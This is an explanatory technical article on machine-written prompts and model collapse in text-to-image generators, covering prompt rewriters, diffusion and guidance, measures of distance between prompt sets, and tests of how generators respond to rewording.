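# Machine-written prompts and model collapse in text-to-image generation

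## How a text-to-image pipeline works and where machine output enters it

A text-to-image generator is a model that takes a written description (the prompt) and returns an image. Developers train generators on large collections of images, each paired with a text that describes it (the caption). In the first widely used systems, people typed the prompts themselves, and almost all the training images came from cameras, artists and designers. Language models now write or expand many prompts, and generated images have spread across the web pages where developers collect training data.

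Text from a language model may differ from the text an image generator was trained on, making the images worse or more alike. Generated images used as training data may also pass their flaws on to the next generator. When diversity or accuracy falls in this way over repeated training, researchers call it model collapse. A short request, "a market in the rain", shows where both problems arise.

### From request to image

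In many current services, a language model called a prompt rewriter edits or expands the user's request before it reaches the image generator. Google Cloud's developer documentation page *Use prompt rewriter* lists three versions of Imagen 4 and one of Imagen 3 that have rewriting on by default. Google warns that turning it off may affect image quality and how well the image matches the request. Developers receive the rewritten prompt only if the original has fewer than 30 words, so they can't see how the rewriter changed longer ones.

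Google's own example shows what a rewriter adds. The 18-word request is for a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat, painted in the style of Van Gogh. Two images come back, each with its own rewritten prompt of more than a hundred words. The prompts are worded differently, but both add a crisp white shirt, a bow tie, dramatic lighting, and a background of blue, green and yellow. This is only one example, but it illustrates how rewrites can differ in wording and still describe much the same picture.

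OpenAI offers a similar arrangement, in which the language model that handles the conversation revises the prompt before it calls the image model. A request for a cat hugging "an otter with an orange scarf" becomes a longer text in which the otter wears the scarf, both animals are "cute and friendly", and the style is "heartwarming". Developers can also skip the conversation and send a prompt straight to the image model, according to OpenAI's *Image generation* guide. For the market, a rewriter might add details the user didn't choose, such as dusk and cobblestones, and return "a bustling open-air market at dusk in heavy rain, vendors under striped awnings, lantern light on wet cobblestones".

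The makers of the strongest commercial systems disclose little of what happens next, as Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation in the New Era*, a survey of the field, point out. Alibaba's Qwen team has published more. Its *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline with four parts:

- The prompt rewriter is a version of Qwen3.5-9B, a language model. The team took detailed image descriptions, stripped details out of them to imitate casual user requests, and trained the rewriter to recover the detailed text. In a later stage the rewriter proposed several prompts, a generator with fixed weights drew them, and automatic scores for consistency, beauty and compliance with textual rules told the rewriter which proposals worked.
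- The text encoder turns the finished prompt into lists of numbers that the generator can use. Qwen-Image-2.0 uses Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model (a model that takes images as input and produces text), and leaves its weights unchanged.
- The diffusion transformer, a neural network, does the drawing. It works on a compressed version of the image, the latent, instead of on pixels.
- The variational autoencoder (VAE) translates between latents and pixels. It shrinks height and width by a factor of 16 and keeps 64 numbers at each position. An image of 512 by 512 pixels, which has 786,432 colour values, becomes a latent of 65,536 numbers.

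The rewriter is a separate model, and a developer can attach one rewriter to many generators. *Qwen-Image-PE* (2026) presents a rewriter for Qwen-Image-2.1 that also works with four other generators, including HunyuanImage-2.1 and FLUX 3 Image Klein. If a rewriter often adds dusk and lanterns to prompts, the same details can therefore recur in images from generators that different companies trained.

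### Diffusion, the seed and the guidance scale

Most current generators learn by repairing damaged images. During training, a program takes a real image $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly one to nearly zero as the step $t$ rises, so noise gradually replaces the image. The network receives the noisy image, the step and the caption, and predicts the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and true noise.

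To make a new image, the program runs the process in reverse. It starts with pure noise, and at each step the network predicts the noise and the program removes part of it. Qwen-Image-2.0 takes 40 steps, or four in a faster version trained to imitate the slower one. Many recent systems use flow matching, a related method in which the network learns the direction of a straight path from noise to image. Autoregressive generators instead build an image from discrete pieces, one after another. Diffusion and flow matching both start from random noise, which matters most for what follows.

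The number that fixes this random start is called the seed, a word also used for the starting noise itself. Some samplers add a little fresh noise along the way, but with those that don't, the same prompt, seed and settings give the same image. A new seed can change the composition as well as the details. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) notes that the network's first guess, made from pure noise, already contains the overall layout, the main colours and the position of objects. One seed may lead to a market seen from above, another to a single stall with a grey street behind it. Anyone who compares two prompts using one image each may therefore be seeing the effect of the seed.

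The guidance scale controls how strongly the prompt pulls on the image. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the usual method. At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt $c$ and another with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the sampler combines them:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t,\varnothing) + s\,[\epsilon(x_t,c)-\epsilon(x_t,\varnothing)]$$

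A scale of $s=0$ ignores the prompt, and $s=1$ gives the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Values above one exaggerate the difference the prompt makes. Ho and Salimans write the same rule with $w=s-1$. The network can handle an empty prompt because training sometimes omits the caption, in 10 per cent of cases for Qwen-Image-2.0.

The loss of variety follows from what this rule favours. If both predictions were exact, guidance would act roughly as if the sampler drew images from a distribution proportional to

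$$p(x\mid c)\,p(c\mid x)^w$$

where $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability of the prompt given the image, or how plainly the image shows what the prompt asks for. Take two pictures that are equally likely without guidance, and suppose that one is three times as recognisable as a market in the rain. With $w=6$ its advantage grows to $3^6$, or 729 to one. Umbrellas and puddles win, and a covered market with rain only on the skylight almost vanishes, although it fits the request. Real networks are not exact, and Ho and Salimans stress that their rule does not correspond to any actual classifier, so the figure gives the direction of the effect and not its size.

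Developers accept the loss because weaker guidance gives most users worse results. In the tests of *Adaptive Auxiliary Prompt Blending for Target-Faithful Diffusion Generation* (2026), images made at a guidance scale of 1 or 2 matched the prompt poorly and looked worse. The standard setting for Stable Diffusion 3, a widely used open generator, is 7. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) also describes images made without guidance as only loosely related to the text.

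### Captions, embeddings and CLIP

During training, a text-to-image generator receives captions in place of prompts. It learns what "market" and "rain" look like from images whose captions contain those words, and it also adapts to the captions' typical length, level of detail and order. People wrote many of the older captions, often as labels for web pages. Developers now also use synthetic captions written by vision-language models.

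Since nobody can read hundreds of millions of pairs, developers need an automatic check that a caption fits its image. The usual check relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes for a text or an image, arranged so that items with similar content receive similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings $u$ and $v$ by the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

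The result is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$, the result is 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but the calculation is the same.

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) puts texts and images into one such space, so that a sentence and a photograph become directly comparable. OpenAI researchers presented it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. One network encodes the images and another the texts. During training CLIP receives a batch of $N$ pairs and learns to pick out the right text for each image. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) gives the loss for one image $v$ with its own text $t_1$ among the $N$ texts:

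$$-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(v,t_1)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(v,t_k)/\tau)}$$

The loss shrinks when the true pair scores higher than the mismatched ones, and $\tau$, which CLIP also learns, sets how much small differences in score affect the loss. A corresponding loss trains CLIP to pick the right image for each text.

The Qwen team runs a CLIP filter in the first stage of its data preparation and discards image-caption pairs with low similarity. A photograph of market stalls in the rain would probably pass with the caption "a market in the rain" and fail with "summer sale, 20% off". Researchers also use CLIP to score how well a generated image fits its prompt.

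### Three routes for machine output

**A language model writes the prompt.** This happens when the pipeline uses a rewriter, or when a person asks a chatbot for a prompt and pastes it in. It doesn't change the generator's weights (the numbers set by training that determine its behaviour). Even when the Qwen team trained its rewriter on feedback from images, only the rewriter's weights changed. But it can narrow the range of requests the generator receives. If a hundred people type "a market in the rain", each may have a different market in mind, but the generator may receive a hundred variations on awnings and lanterns.

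**A description of an image becomes the next prompt.** A vision-language model describes the picture of the market, and a generator draws a new image from the description. Repeating these steps makes a description loop. No weights change here either. Suppose the first image has a red umbrella in front and a fish stall at the back, and the description mentions the umbrella but leaves out the stall. The stall can then return in later images only by chance.

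Products come close to such loops. *Generation Navigator* (2026) contrasts prompt rewriters, which act before an image exists, with its own system, which also chooses what to do after each image and so closes the loop. OpenAI's service carries earlier images into later turns of a conversation, so the next step can use the image as well as words about it and has more information than in a loop that keeps only the words. Errors can still build up when the image is kept. Wu and colleagues observe that in repeated editing, a small change in a character's identity grows over later steps, and even the VAE's errors become visible after several passes.

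**Generated images enter the training set.** Someone posts the picture of the market on a website, a crawler collects it with the text beside it, and a developer trains the next generator on the pair. This step does change the weights. The old generator stays as it was, but the new one, or an updated version of the old one, learns from the image as if it were evidence of what markets look like. Repeating this process is a retraining loop, and each cycle of generating data and training on it is a round.

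Developers also add artificial images to the training data on purpose. The Qwen team adds what it calls synthetic data at the third of its six training stages, to widen the range of images at a higher resolution. That term can cover rendered text and graphics as well as a generator's output. The team also runs an automated cycle that collects the model's failures, gathers new data to fix them and starts another round of training. People review and filter the new data.

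Machine-written text and machine-made images can enter training data together. If a language model adds dusk and cobblestones to a prompt for a picture of a market, and a site posts the image with the rewritten prompt beside it, the language model has written the caption and indirectly put those details in the image. Training another generator on this pair passes on the language model's habits, even if the language model was never part of that generator's pipeline.

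### Distribution shift, model collapse and mode collapse

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. A text-to-image generator is trained on captions and then receives prompts, so whether human or machine-written prompts differ more from its training data depends on the captions. If the captions were long and detailed, a short human prompt such as "a market in the rain" is an unusual input. A rewriter that learned to produce caption-like text, as Qwen's did, can bring the prompt closer to the training data in length and detail, but it may also introduce stock phrases that the captions seldom contained. Machine-written prompts and description loops can therefore cause or reduce a shift, but they do not change the trained model.

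Model collapse is a progressive loss of diversity or accuracy in models repeatedly retrained on generated data. Rare things tend to disappear first, because a limited sample of images may miss them and the next model cannot learn what is missing from its training data. For example, a model might stop producing flooded night markets while its ordinary markets still look fine, so the early losses are easy to overlook. Later rounds may produce images that are nearly all alike, or wrong.

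Mode collapse is different from model collapse. A mode is a peak in a distribution, in this case a common type of image, and a model with mode collapse produces too few types. This can happen in a single model, without generated training data or a second round of training. Researchers first encountered the problem in generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generator trained to fool a second network, but diffusion models have it too. Li, Liu and Kawaguchi (2026), in *Initialization is Half the Battle*, report that different seeds often produce much the same stereotyped picture. In a small artificial problem with nine modes, their model produced only five when it started from ordinary random noise. When they chose the starting noise to avoid regions where guidance pulls hard, the same model produced all nine.

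Li and colleagues also tested 1,000 prompts on a real generator, with ten seeds each. For each seed, they measured the distance between the network's first guess with the prompt and its first guess without it. Prompts with a larger average distance tended to give less varied images, with a moderate rank correlation of −0.4. Because this correlation compares averages for whole prompts, part of it may reflect the prompts rather than the starting noise. The toy problem gives cleaner evidence that the starting noise matters, though it is much simpler than any real set of images.

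If a model produces the same market a hundred times at a guidance scale of 7, a lower scale or better-chosen noise may bring back other markets, because the weights still hold them. After model collapse, the weights no longer hold the rarer markets, so changing the settings cannot recover them. A hundred similar pictures from one model are not enough to tell which has happened. A researcher has to compare versions of the model from successive training rounds, using the same prompts and guidance, and has to know that the later versions were trained on generated images.

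## How prompts written by people and by language models differ

Whether language models narrow the range of prompts depends on how varied human prompts were to begin with. Two large public collections give some idea of that variety. DiffusionDB has about 1.8 million different prompts, collected over two weeks in October 2022 from the official Stable Diffusion server on Discord, a chat service. Experienced users and early adopters wrote most of them. Civiverse covers more than 6.5 million images posted between October 2023 and April 2024 on CivitAI, a site where people share modified versions of Stable Diffusion.

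### What people type

Many of these prompts consist of a subject followed by a list of tags. One DiffusionDB prompt begins "epic gorilla battle, wlop, concept art, digital painting, trending on artstation" (wlop is an artist, and ArtStation is a website where artists show their work). In *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems*, Xie, Pan and colleagues (2023) counted the words in DiffusionDB and two smaller logs. Of 2.2 million DiffusionDB prompts, about 654,000 contain "detailed" and about 485,000 contain "artstation". Of the 50 most frequent terms across the three logs, 25 concern form, such as medium, style or sharpness, while nine concern the subject and three the mood or purpose. This is partly to be expected, since requests for a gorilla and for a castle have different subjects but can both end in "highly detailed".

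De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2024), in *Patterns of Creativity*, gave prompts from DiffusionDB and Civiverse three originality scores. Lexical originality adds up the rarity of the words and subtracts penalties for repetition and for very common words. Word-sequence originality takes each pair of neighbouring words and averages $-\log P(w_{i+1}\mid w_i)$, so "underwater" after "sunset" adds more than "sunset" after "beautiful". Thematic originality applies the same idea to the topics $t_i$ in a prompt and to pairs of topics that occur together:

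$$S=-\sum_i \log P(t_i)-\sum_{i<j}\log P(t_i,t_j)$$

With natural logarithms, a topic that occurs in half of all prompts adds 0.7 to the first sum, and one that occurs in 1% of them adds 4.6.

A clustering algorithm then sorted the scores into low, moderate and high classes. Nearly 70 per cent of Civiverse prompts fell into the low class for thematic originality. DiffusionDB prompts also tended towards low originality, but less strongly, and a larger share of them used unusual words.

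These shares depend on the method. The algorithm sets the class boundaries from the data, so "low" has no fixed meaning outside the collection, and the topic model can miss very rare topics. To keep long prompts from automatically getting higher lexical scores, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic multiply the score by the prompt's length as a fraction of the longest prompt, but that multiplier also rises with length.

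In a comparison of portraits from DiffusionDB, images from 975 prompts in the high lexical class were more spread out than images from 975 prompts in the low class. Their average distance from the centre of their cluster was 6.75, against 5.42 for the low class. But prompts with rarer words probably asked for different portraits too, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of wording from the effect of content.

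A follow-up paper, *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic, 2025), traced Civiverse month by month. Between 40 and 50 per cent of each month's submissions were exact duplicates. Many of these may come from people who resubmitted a prompt to get a new seed, so the figure that excludes exact copies is more informative. In a sample of about 2.5 million distinct prompts, cut to 20 words each, 66.8 per cent still had a near-duplicate.

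Two prompts counted as near-duplicates if their Jaccard similarity, the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words across both, was at least 0.8. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic describe this as at least 16 shared words out of 20, but two prompts with 20 distinct words each must share 18 to reach 0.8.

They also calculated the effective number of words, $e^H$, where

$$H=-\sum_w p(w)\ln p(w)$$

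and $p(w)$ is a word's share of the whole text. Two words that occur equally often give a result of 2. If one of them makes up 90 per cent of the text, the result drops to 1.4. For Civiverse, the figure fell from about 3,500 in early 2024 to below 2,000 in April.

Some of the uniformity in human prompts may come from people learning what a new family of generators responds to. Pony Diffusion XL came out in January 2024 and uses fixed quality tags such as "score_9" and "score_8_up". Combinations of these tags had been absent from prompts before, but appeared in 39.58 per cent of them in February.

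Heavy users also have a large influence on the totals. The 47 per cent of users who resubmitted prompts in every month they were active contributed 72 per cent of the distinct prompts. People may not have written every prompt in Civiverse, either. One prompt in its top class for lexical originality includes the phrase "gentle breeze that whispers through the field", which a chatbot could easily have written.

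### What language models write

The length of a machine-written prompt depends largely on the instructions given to the language model. *MineTheGap* (2025), a method for finding biases in generators, asks its language model for prompts of three to eight words. *CaptionQA* (2025) tested machine-written captions whose average length was 21, 317 or 471 words, depending on which of three instructions was used.

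Machine-written prompts can be shorter than human ones and vary less in length. For *PromptMap* (2025), an experimental interface for image generation, a language model wrote prompts that averaged 17.2 tokens (words or pieces of words), with a standard deviation of 3.7. The human-written prompts in DiffusionDB averaged 38.0 tokens, with a standard deviation of 22.3. The standard deviation was therefore 22 per cent of the average for the machine-written prompts and 59 per cent for the human ones.

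Prompt rewriters usually make prompts longer. *SCMAPR* (2026), a rewriting system for video generators, turned test prompts of roughly one to 12 words into prompts of up to 82 words. But a rewriter in the *VISTA* (2025) experiments shortened long descriptions of several scenes because its guidelines recommended fewer details than the originals had.

Test prompts are a poor substitute for what users type. *EvalMuse-40K* (2024) points out that most prompts used to test image generators come from templates, language models or researchers, and only a few come from users.

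*Wan* (2025), the report on a family of video generators, gives three examples of what the extra words in a rewritten prompt contain. In one, the user asks in ten words for a camera to follow a motorboat that is chasing dolphins. The rewrite, about a hundred words in English translation, adds a documentary style, an excited driver in a life jacket and helmet, smooth-skinned dolphins that leap and dive, a blue sky, sunshine, a shimmering sea, white clouds and a medium shot. These are roughly a dozen or more new attributes. None contradicts the request, but the user didn't ask for any of them. Extra detail can also be irrelevant, and *Prune to Expand* (2026) removes sentences with little connection to the user's intent from the detailed captions it uses to train rewriters.

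Machine-written prompts also have stock phrases. Two of the three *Wan* rewrites, one about a Viking fighting a mammoth and the other about a potato king on his throne, end with almost the same sentence, which specifies a close-up from a high angle. The developers' instructions explain some of this regularity, because they told the language model to begin with the style, summarise the content and then add detail. The human tags are often about quality ("masterpiece", "8k"), while these rewrites repeatedly describe light, atmosphere and camera position.

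Different instructions can change such habits. *REALIS* (2026), a collection of images for testing detectors of generated pictures, has nearly three million prompts written by a language model that was told not to invent details or use quality adjectives. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) reports that the same vision-language model writes markedly different captions when given different instructions.

Vocabulary is harder to compare because most of the evidence comes from texts other than prompts. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) compared texts by 240 people with texts from four ChatGPT models, using six measures that included the variety of words and how evenly the writer used them. The models differed from people on all six. ChatGPT-4.5 had a more diverse vocabulary than the older models, yet its texts were among the least like human writing.

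*Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) studied short clues for pictures in a game, which are closer to image prompts. It compared 4,200 clues from six models with 2,000 from people. Each of twelve features, such as word length and the share of nouns, separated the two groups only weakly. But the models' clues were more alike as a set, and only 23 per cent of the human clues fell within the range of the models' clues. People used more cultural references, while the models tended to describe the picture. The models were told to write three to six words, which may explain some of the similarity among their clues.

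A fair comparison of prompts would give people and language models the same requests. *AtelierEval* (2026) does this with 48 people, eight models and a common set of 360 tasks. It scores how well the prompts and images fulfil the task, so its results measure skill at prompting more than differences in wording.

### Three ways to measure the distance between texts

The comparisons so far each cover one feature. Researchers also use measures that express the overall difference between two sets of prompts as a single number.

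Jensen-Shannon divergence compares word frequencies. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the shares of each word in the two sets, and let $M$ be their average. The divergence is

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D(P\Vert M)+\tfrac12 D(Q\Vert M),\qquad D(P\Vert M)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{m_i}$$

Suppose the prompts contain only the words "rain" and "market". One set uses them equally, so its shares are (0.5, 0.5), and the other has shares of (0.9, 0.1). The average is (0.7, 0.3), and the two parts are

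$$D(P\Vert M)=0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.7}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.3}\approx0.087$$

$$D(Q\Vert M)=0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.7}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.3}\approx0.116$$

Their mean is about 0.10 nats (using natural logarithms), or 0.15 bits (using base-two logarithms). Identical shares give zero, and sets with no words in common give the maximum of 0.69 nats, or one bit.

Counts of single words (unigrams) ignore order, so they are the same for "red umbrella, grey street" and "grey umbrella, red street". Counts of neighbouring pairs (bigrams) distinguish the two prompts, but most pairs are rare, so even two samples from the same source can show a sizeable bigram divergence.

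Fréchet distance works with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the content of each text. It reduces each set to an average embedding $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the numbers vary and how they vary together:

$$\mathrm{FD}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

If each text had just one number, this would be the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. The prompt lengths from *PromptMap* and DiffusionDB can serve as an illustration:

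$$(38.0-17.2)^2+(22.3-3.7)^2\approx433+346=779$$

Nearly half of the distance comes from the difference in spread. With real embeddings, the result depends on the encoder. Two sets of prompts can also have the same average and covariance but contain different kinds of text.

MAUVE, a 2021 measure for comparing machine-written and human text, also starts with embeddings. It groups similar texts from both sets into clusters and calculates the share of each set that falls into each cluster. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) describes such methods as divergences over quantized distributions, meaning that they replace the continuous range of embeddings with a limited number of clusters.

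MAUVE then compares each set with mixtures of the two, from nearly all $P$ to nearly all $Q$. If the cluster shares were (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1), the equal mixture would give the same two values as before, 0.087 and 0.116. Jensen-Shannon divergence averages them. MAUVE converts each value $D$ to $e^{-cD}$, where $c$ is usually 5, which gives 0.65 and 0.56 as the coordinates of one point on a curve. The other mixtures give the rest of the curve, and the score is the area under it. A score near one means the sets are very similar, and a score near zero means they barely overlap.

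### How close rewritten prompts come to training captions

*Qwen-Image-PE* reports all three measures for each rewriter it tests. The rewriters expanded the requests in Qwen-Image-Bench, a test set for image generation, and the team compared the results with an equal number of captions from the training data of Qwen-Image-2.1, the generator that receives the prompts. Qwen-3.8-Max, a general language model, worked from instructions alone, while the two versions of Qwen-Image-PE had learned from detailed image captions. The team computed Fréchet distance and MAUVE on embeddings from the generator's text encoder, and Jensen-Shannon divergence from token counts alone.

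| Measure | Qwen-3.8-Max | Qwen-Image-PE-9B | Qwen-Image-PE-397B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jensen-Shannon, unigrams | 0.229 | 0.111 | 0.105 |
| Jensen-Shannon, bigrams | 0.539 | 0.347 | 0.329 |
| Fréchet distance | 0.0709 | 0.0221 | 0.0207 |
| MAUVE | 0.032 | 0.221 | 0.414 |

Prompts are closer to the captions when divergence and distance are lower and MAUVE is higher. On every measure, both trained rewriters produce prompts much closer to the captions than Qwen-3.8-Max does. The two rewriters hardly differ on the first three measures, but the larger one has almost twice the MAUVE score, so the size of a gap depends a lot on the measure.

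All three rewriters received the same requests, so differences in subject matter can't easily explain their order. Subject matter may explain some of the remaining distance, since the captions describe whatever was in the training images. Comparing two samples of captions would show how much distance to expect by chance, but the table doesn't include this baseline.

*CAPE-T2V* (Jia, Hua and Zhang, 2026) offers some evidence from video generation on how much the writer contributes to differences between sets of texts. A trained rewriter expanded short test prompts into a fixed six-part layout. The paper compares the expanded prompts with two sets of training captions in the same layout, both based on the same video descriptions. The same rewriter wrote one set, and a different language model wrote the other. With texts of matching length, the squared maximum mean discrepancy, another distance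 between sets of embeddings, was 0.0682 for the rewriter's captions and 0.0764 for the other model's. Using the same writer for both prompts and captions reduced the distance by only about a tenth. Much of the rest may come from differences between the scenes.

If a vision-language model wrote the training captions, a short human prompt can differ more from the training data than a machine-written one does. *Wan* gives this as the reason for rewriting users' prompts, which are significantly shorter than the captions used in training.

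A language model doesn't automatically write prompts that resemble a generator's training prompts. *The Devil is in the Prompts* (2025) argues that earlier rewriters lacked guidance on the vocabulary and sentence structure of those prompts. *Waver* (2025), another video system, gives its rewriter examples of training captions to imitate.

If a generator was trained on tags, a person's list of tags may be closer to its training captions than a fluent paragraph is. Prompts and captions can differ even when people wrote both. Xie and colleagues found a considerable gap between user prompts and the captions in open training data. *i1* (2026), a report on an open generator, notes that some prompts are longer than the training captions.

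These distances do not measure whether the images get worse. Images from the Qwen-3.8-Max prompts, which are the furthest from the captions in the table, scored 59.59 on Qwen-Image-Bench, against 54.36 for images from the original requests. The comparison in *Qwen-Image-PE* leaves out the original requests, so their distance from the captions is unknown. Being close to the captions is not enough to make a prompt good either. If a rewriter answered every request with a random caption from the training data, its prompts would be almost indistinguishable from the captions on all three measures, but the images would often not match the requests.

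## Measuring how a generator responds to changes in wording

"A market in the rain" and "a rainy market" describe the same scene. If a generator draws crowded stalls for one and an empty street for the other, the cause may be the wording or the seed, which changes the image even when the prompt stays the same. Wording sensitivity is how much the images change, beyond the variation caused by the seed, when the wording changes but the meaning does not. The distance between two texts doesn't measure this, because very different texts can produce much the same picture. Measuring it requires a way to compare images, several images for each wording, and paraphrases that preserve the meaning.

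### Four measures for images

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is the Fréchet distance between the embeddings of real images and those of generated images, computed with Inception, an image classifier. As with texts, it adds the difference between the average embeddings to the difference in their spread. A lower value means that the two sets are more alike. FID compares whole sets of images and ignores the prompts, so shuffling the images among the prompts would leave it unchanged. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* that FID also mixes quality with variety. Suppose each embedding were a single number, and the real images had an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A generator with an average of 6 and the right standard deviation would get an FID of 1. A generator with the right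 average and a standard deviation of 1 would also get an FID of 1, although its fault is a lack of variety.

CLIPScore measures how well one image fits one text. CLIP computes an embedding $u$ for the text and $v$ for the image, and the score is their cosine similarity, with negative values set to zero:

$$\mathrm{CLIPScore}=w\,\max(\cos(u,v),0)$$

The constant $w$ only rescales the result. *MetaLogic* (Shen, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports that CLIP is unreliable on fine detail, logic and complex prompts. An image of a red umbrella on a grey street may therefore score almost as well with "a grey umbrella on a red street". When a prompt rewriter is used, the image can be scored against either the original request or the rewrite. A picture with dusk and lanterns may fit the rewrite better than the request, but only the score against the request shows whether the user got what they asked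 for.

Question-based scores break the prompt into parts. In TIFA, a well-known example, a language model turns the prompt into $N$ questions with expected answers $a_i$, and a second model answers them from the image. The score is the share of answers $\hat a_i$ that match:

$$\mathrm{TIFA}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[\hat a_i=a_i]$$

For the market prompt, the questions might be "Is there a market?" and "Is it raining?", and an image of a sunny market would score 0.5. TIFA agrees with human ratings much better than CLIPScore does, but it depends heavily on the two models that write and answer the questions, as *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* (Vemishetty and Arora, 2025) notes in its review of such measures. The questions also cover only what the prompt mentions, so an image of a rainy market with an elephant in it would get full marks, as would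 each of a hundred identical images of a rainy market.

The Vendi score measures variety, and it needs neither a prompt nor a reference set. For $n$ images, it starts from a table $K$ of the similarities between every two images, usually the cosine similarities of their embeddings. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$ give the weight of each independent direction in which the images differ, and the score is

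$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\right)$$

This is the same calculation as the effective number of words, with eigenvalues in place of word shares. A set of identical images scores 1, and a set of $n$ completely dissimilar images scores $n$. Take three images, two of them identical and the third unrelated:

$$\frac{K}{3}=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

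The eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The identical pair acts as one image with two thirds of the weight, and the zero adds nothing, so

$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\left(-\tfrac23\ln\tfrac23-\tfrac13\ln\tfrac13\right)\approx\exp(0.637)\approx1.89$$

The result falls short of two because the two kinds of picture are not equally common.

The score depends on the network that computes the embeddings. If another network gave the third image a similarity of 0.5 to the pair, the score for the same three images would drop to about 1.67. A high score also doesn't mean that the images are good, since a set of failed images unrelated to the prompt can easily score higher than a set of good ones.

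### What people count as variety

A hundred pictures of red apples in different kitchens vary in background but not in the colour of the apples. Albuquerque and colleagues therefore asked people to judge the variety of one named attribute at a time. They first built ten test cases in which they knew the right answer. In some sets of images the attribute varied while the object stayed the same, and in others the reverse was true. Experts compared two sets and chose one of four answers: left more diverse, right more diverse, equally diverse, or unable to answer.

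With four images in each set, the experts were right 30 per cent of the time when nobody told them which attribute to judge, and 82.5 per cent of the time when they knew. With eight images in each set, the figures were 26.7 and 53.3 per cent. Asking the experts to start by counting the different values of the attribute raised the 53.3 per cent to 77.9 per cent.

The main study compared five generators on 86 pairs of an object and an attribute, such as apples and colour. Albuquerque and colleagues collected 24,591 judgements, including those from the pilot runs. Leaving out ties, the set with the higher Vendi score was the one the raters chose in about 65 per cent of comparisons, against 50 per cent expected by chance. Agreement rose to about 80 per cent when the raters' counts for the two sets differed by more than four, but only 24 per cent of the data met that condition. A drop in the Vendi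 score is therefore fair evidence that images have become more alike if it is large, but weak evidence if it is small.

One test case also shows that varied words don't always produce varied images. The researchers had labelled a set of eight chairs as diverse, but every rater counted only three or four types. The prompts probably named materials such as metal, iron and aluminium, which look much the same in a picture.

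### Separating the wording from the seed

A test of wording sensitivity can follow these steps:

1. Choose the meanings to test, for example 100 scenes that include counts, colours and positions as well as single objects.
2. Write several paraphrases of each, preferably by more than one writer.
3. Check that the paraphrases keep the meaning. Readers can list what each wording requires the picture to show, and the researcher drops any wording whose list differs.
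4. Draw several images per wording with different seeds, with the prompt rewriter off and all other settings fixed.
5. Compare the distances between images from different wordings with the distances between images from the same wording.

The last step gives the wording sensitivity $S$ as a difference between two averages:

$$S=D_{\text{between wordings}}-D_{\text{between seeds}}$$

In a hypothetical example, images from two paraphrases are 0.26 apart on average, measured as one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Images from the same paraphrase with different seeds are 0.20 apart, so the wording accounts for 0.06. Without the second comparison, a researcher would attribute all 0.26 to the wording and overstate its effect by a factor of more than four.

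Both averages should compare images with different seeds. Two images with the same seed often share a layout, so their distance may be only 0.12 even if the wording matters. Subtracting 0.20 from that would give a meaningless negative sensitivity. Comparisons at a single seed can show what a particular word changes, but they need their own baseline.

The choice of distance matters too. With cosine distance and embeddings scaled to length one, $S$ works out as half the squared distance between the average embeddings of the two wordings:

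$$S=\tfrac12\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2$$

$S$ responds mainly to a change in the typical image and only slightly to a change in variety. For example, if images from wording A were 0.10 apart and images from wording B were 0.30 apart, the average distance between seeds would be 0.20, and $S$ could be as low as 0.006. A researcher who suspects that machine-written prompts make images more alike should report the spread, or the Vendi score, for each wording separately.

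Four wordings with eight seeds each give 32 images per meaning, or 3,200 images for 100 meanings. To see how large $S$ can get by chance, the researcher can repeatedly shuffle each meaning's images among its wordings and recalculate $S$ each time. If the real value is no larger than most of the shuffled values, the researcher has found no effect of wording.

Early work shows how difficult it is to check that rewording has preserved meaning. Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift*, altered image captions in 16 ways, from typing errors to passive sentences. If the embeddings of the old and new captions were too far apart, a program altered the caption again, up to 100 times. But captions with similar embeddings can still describe different pictures. The paper's own examples include "an old orange metal bowl strainer"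 for a strainer that wasn't old, and a "towl" in place of a "bowl".

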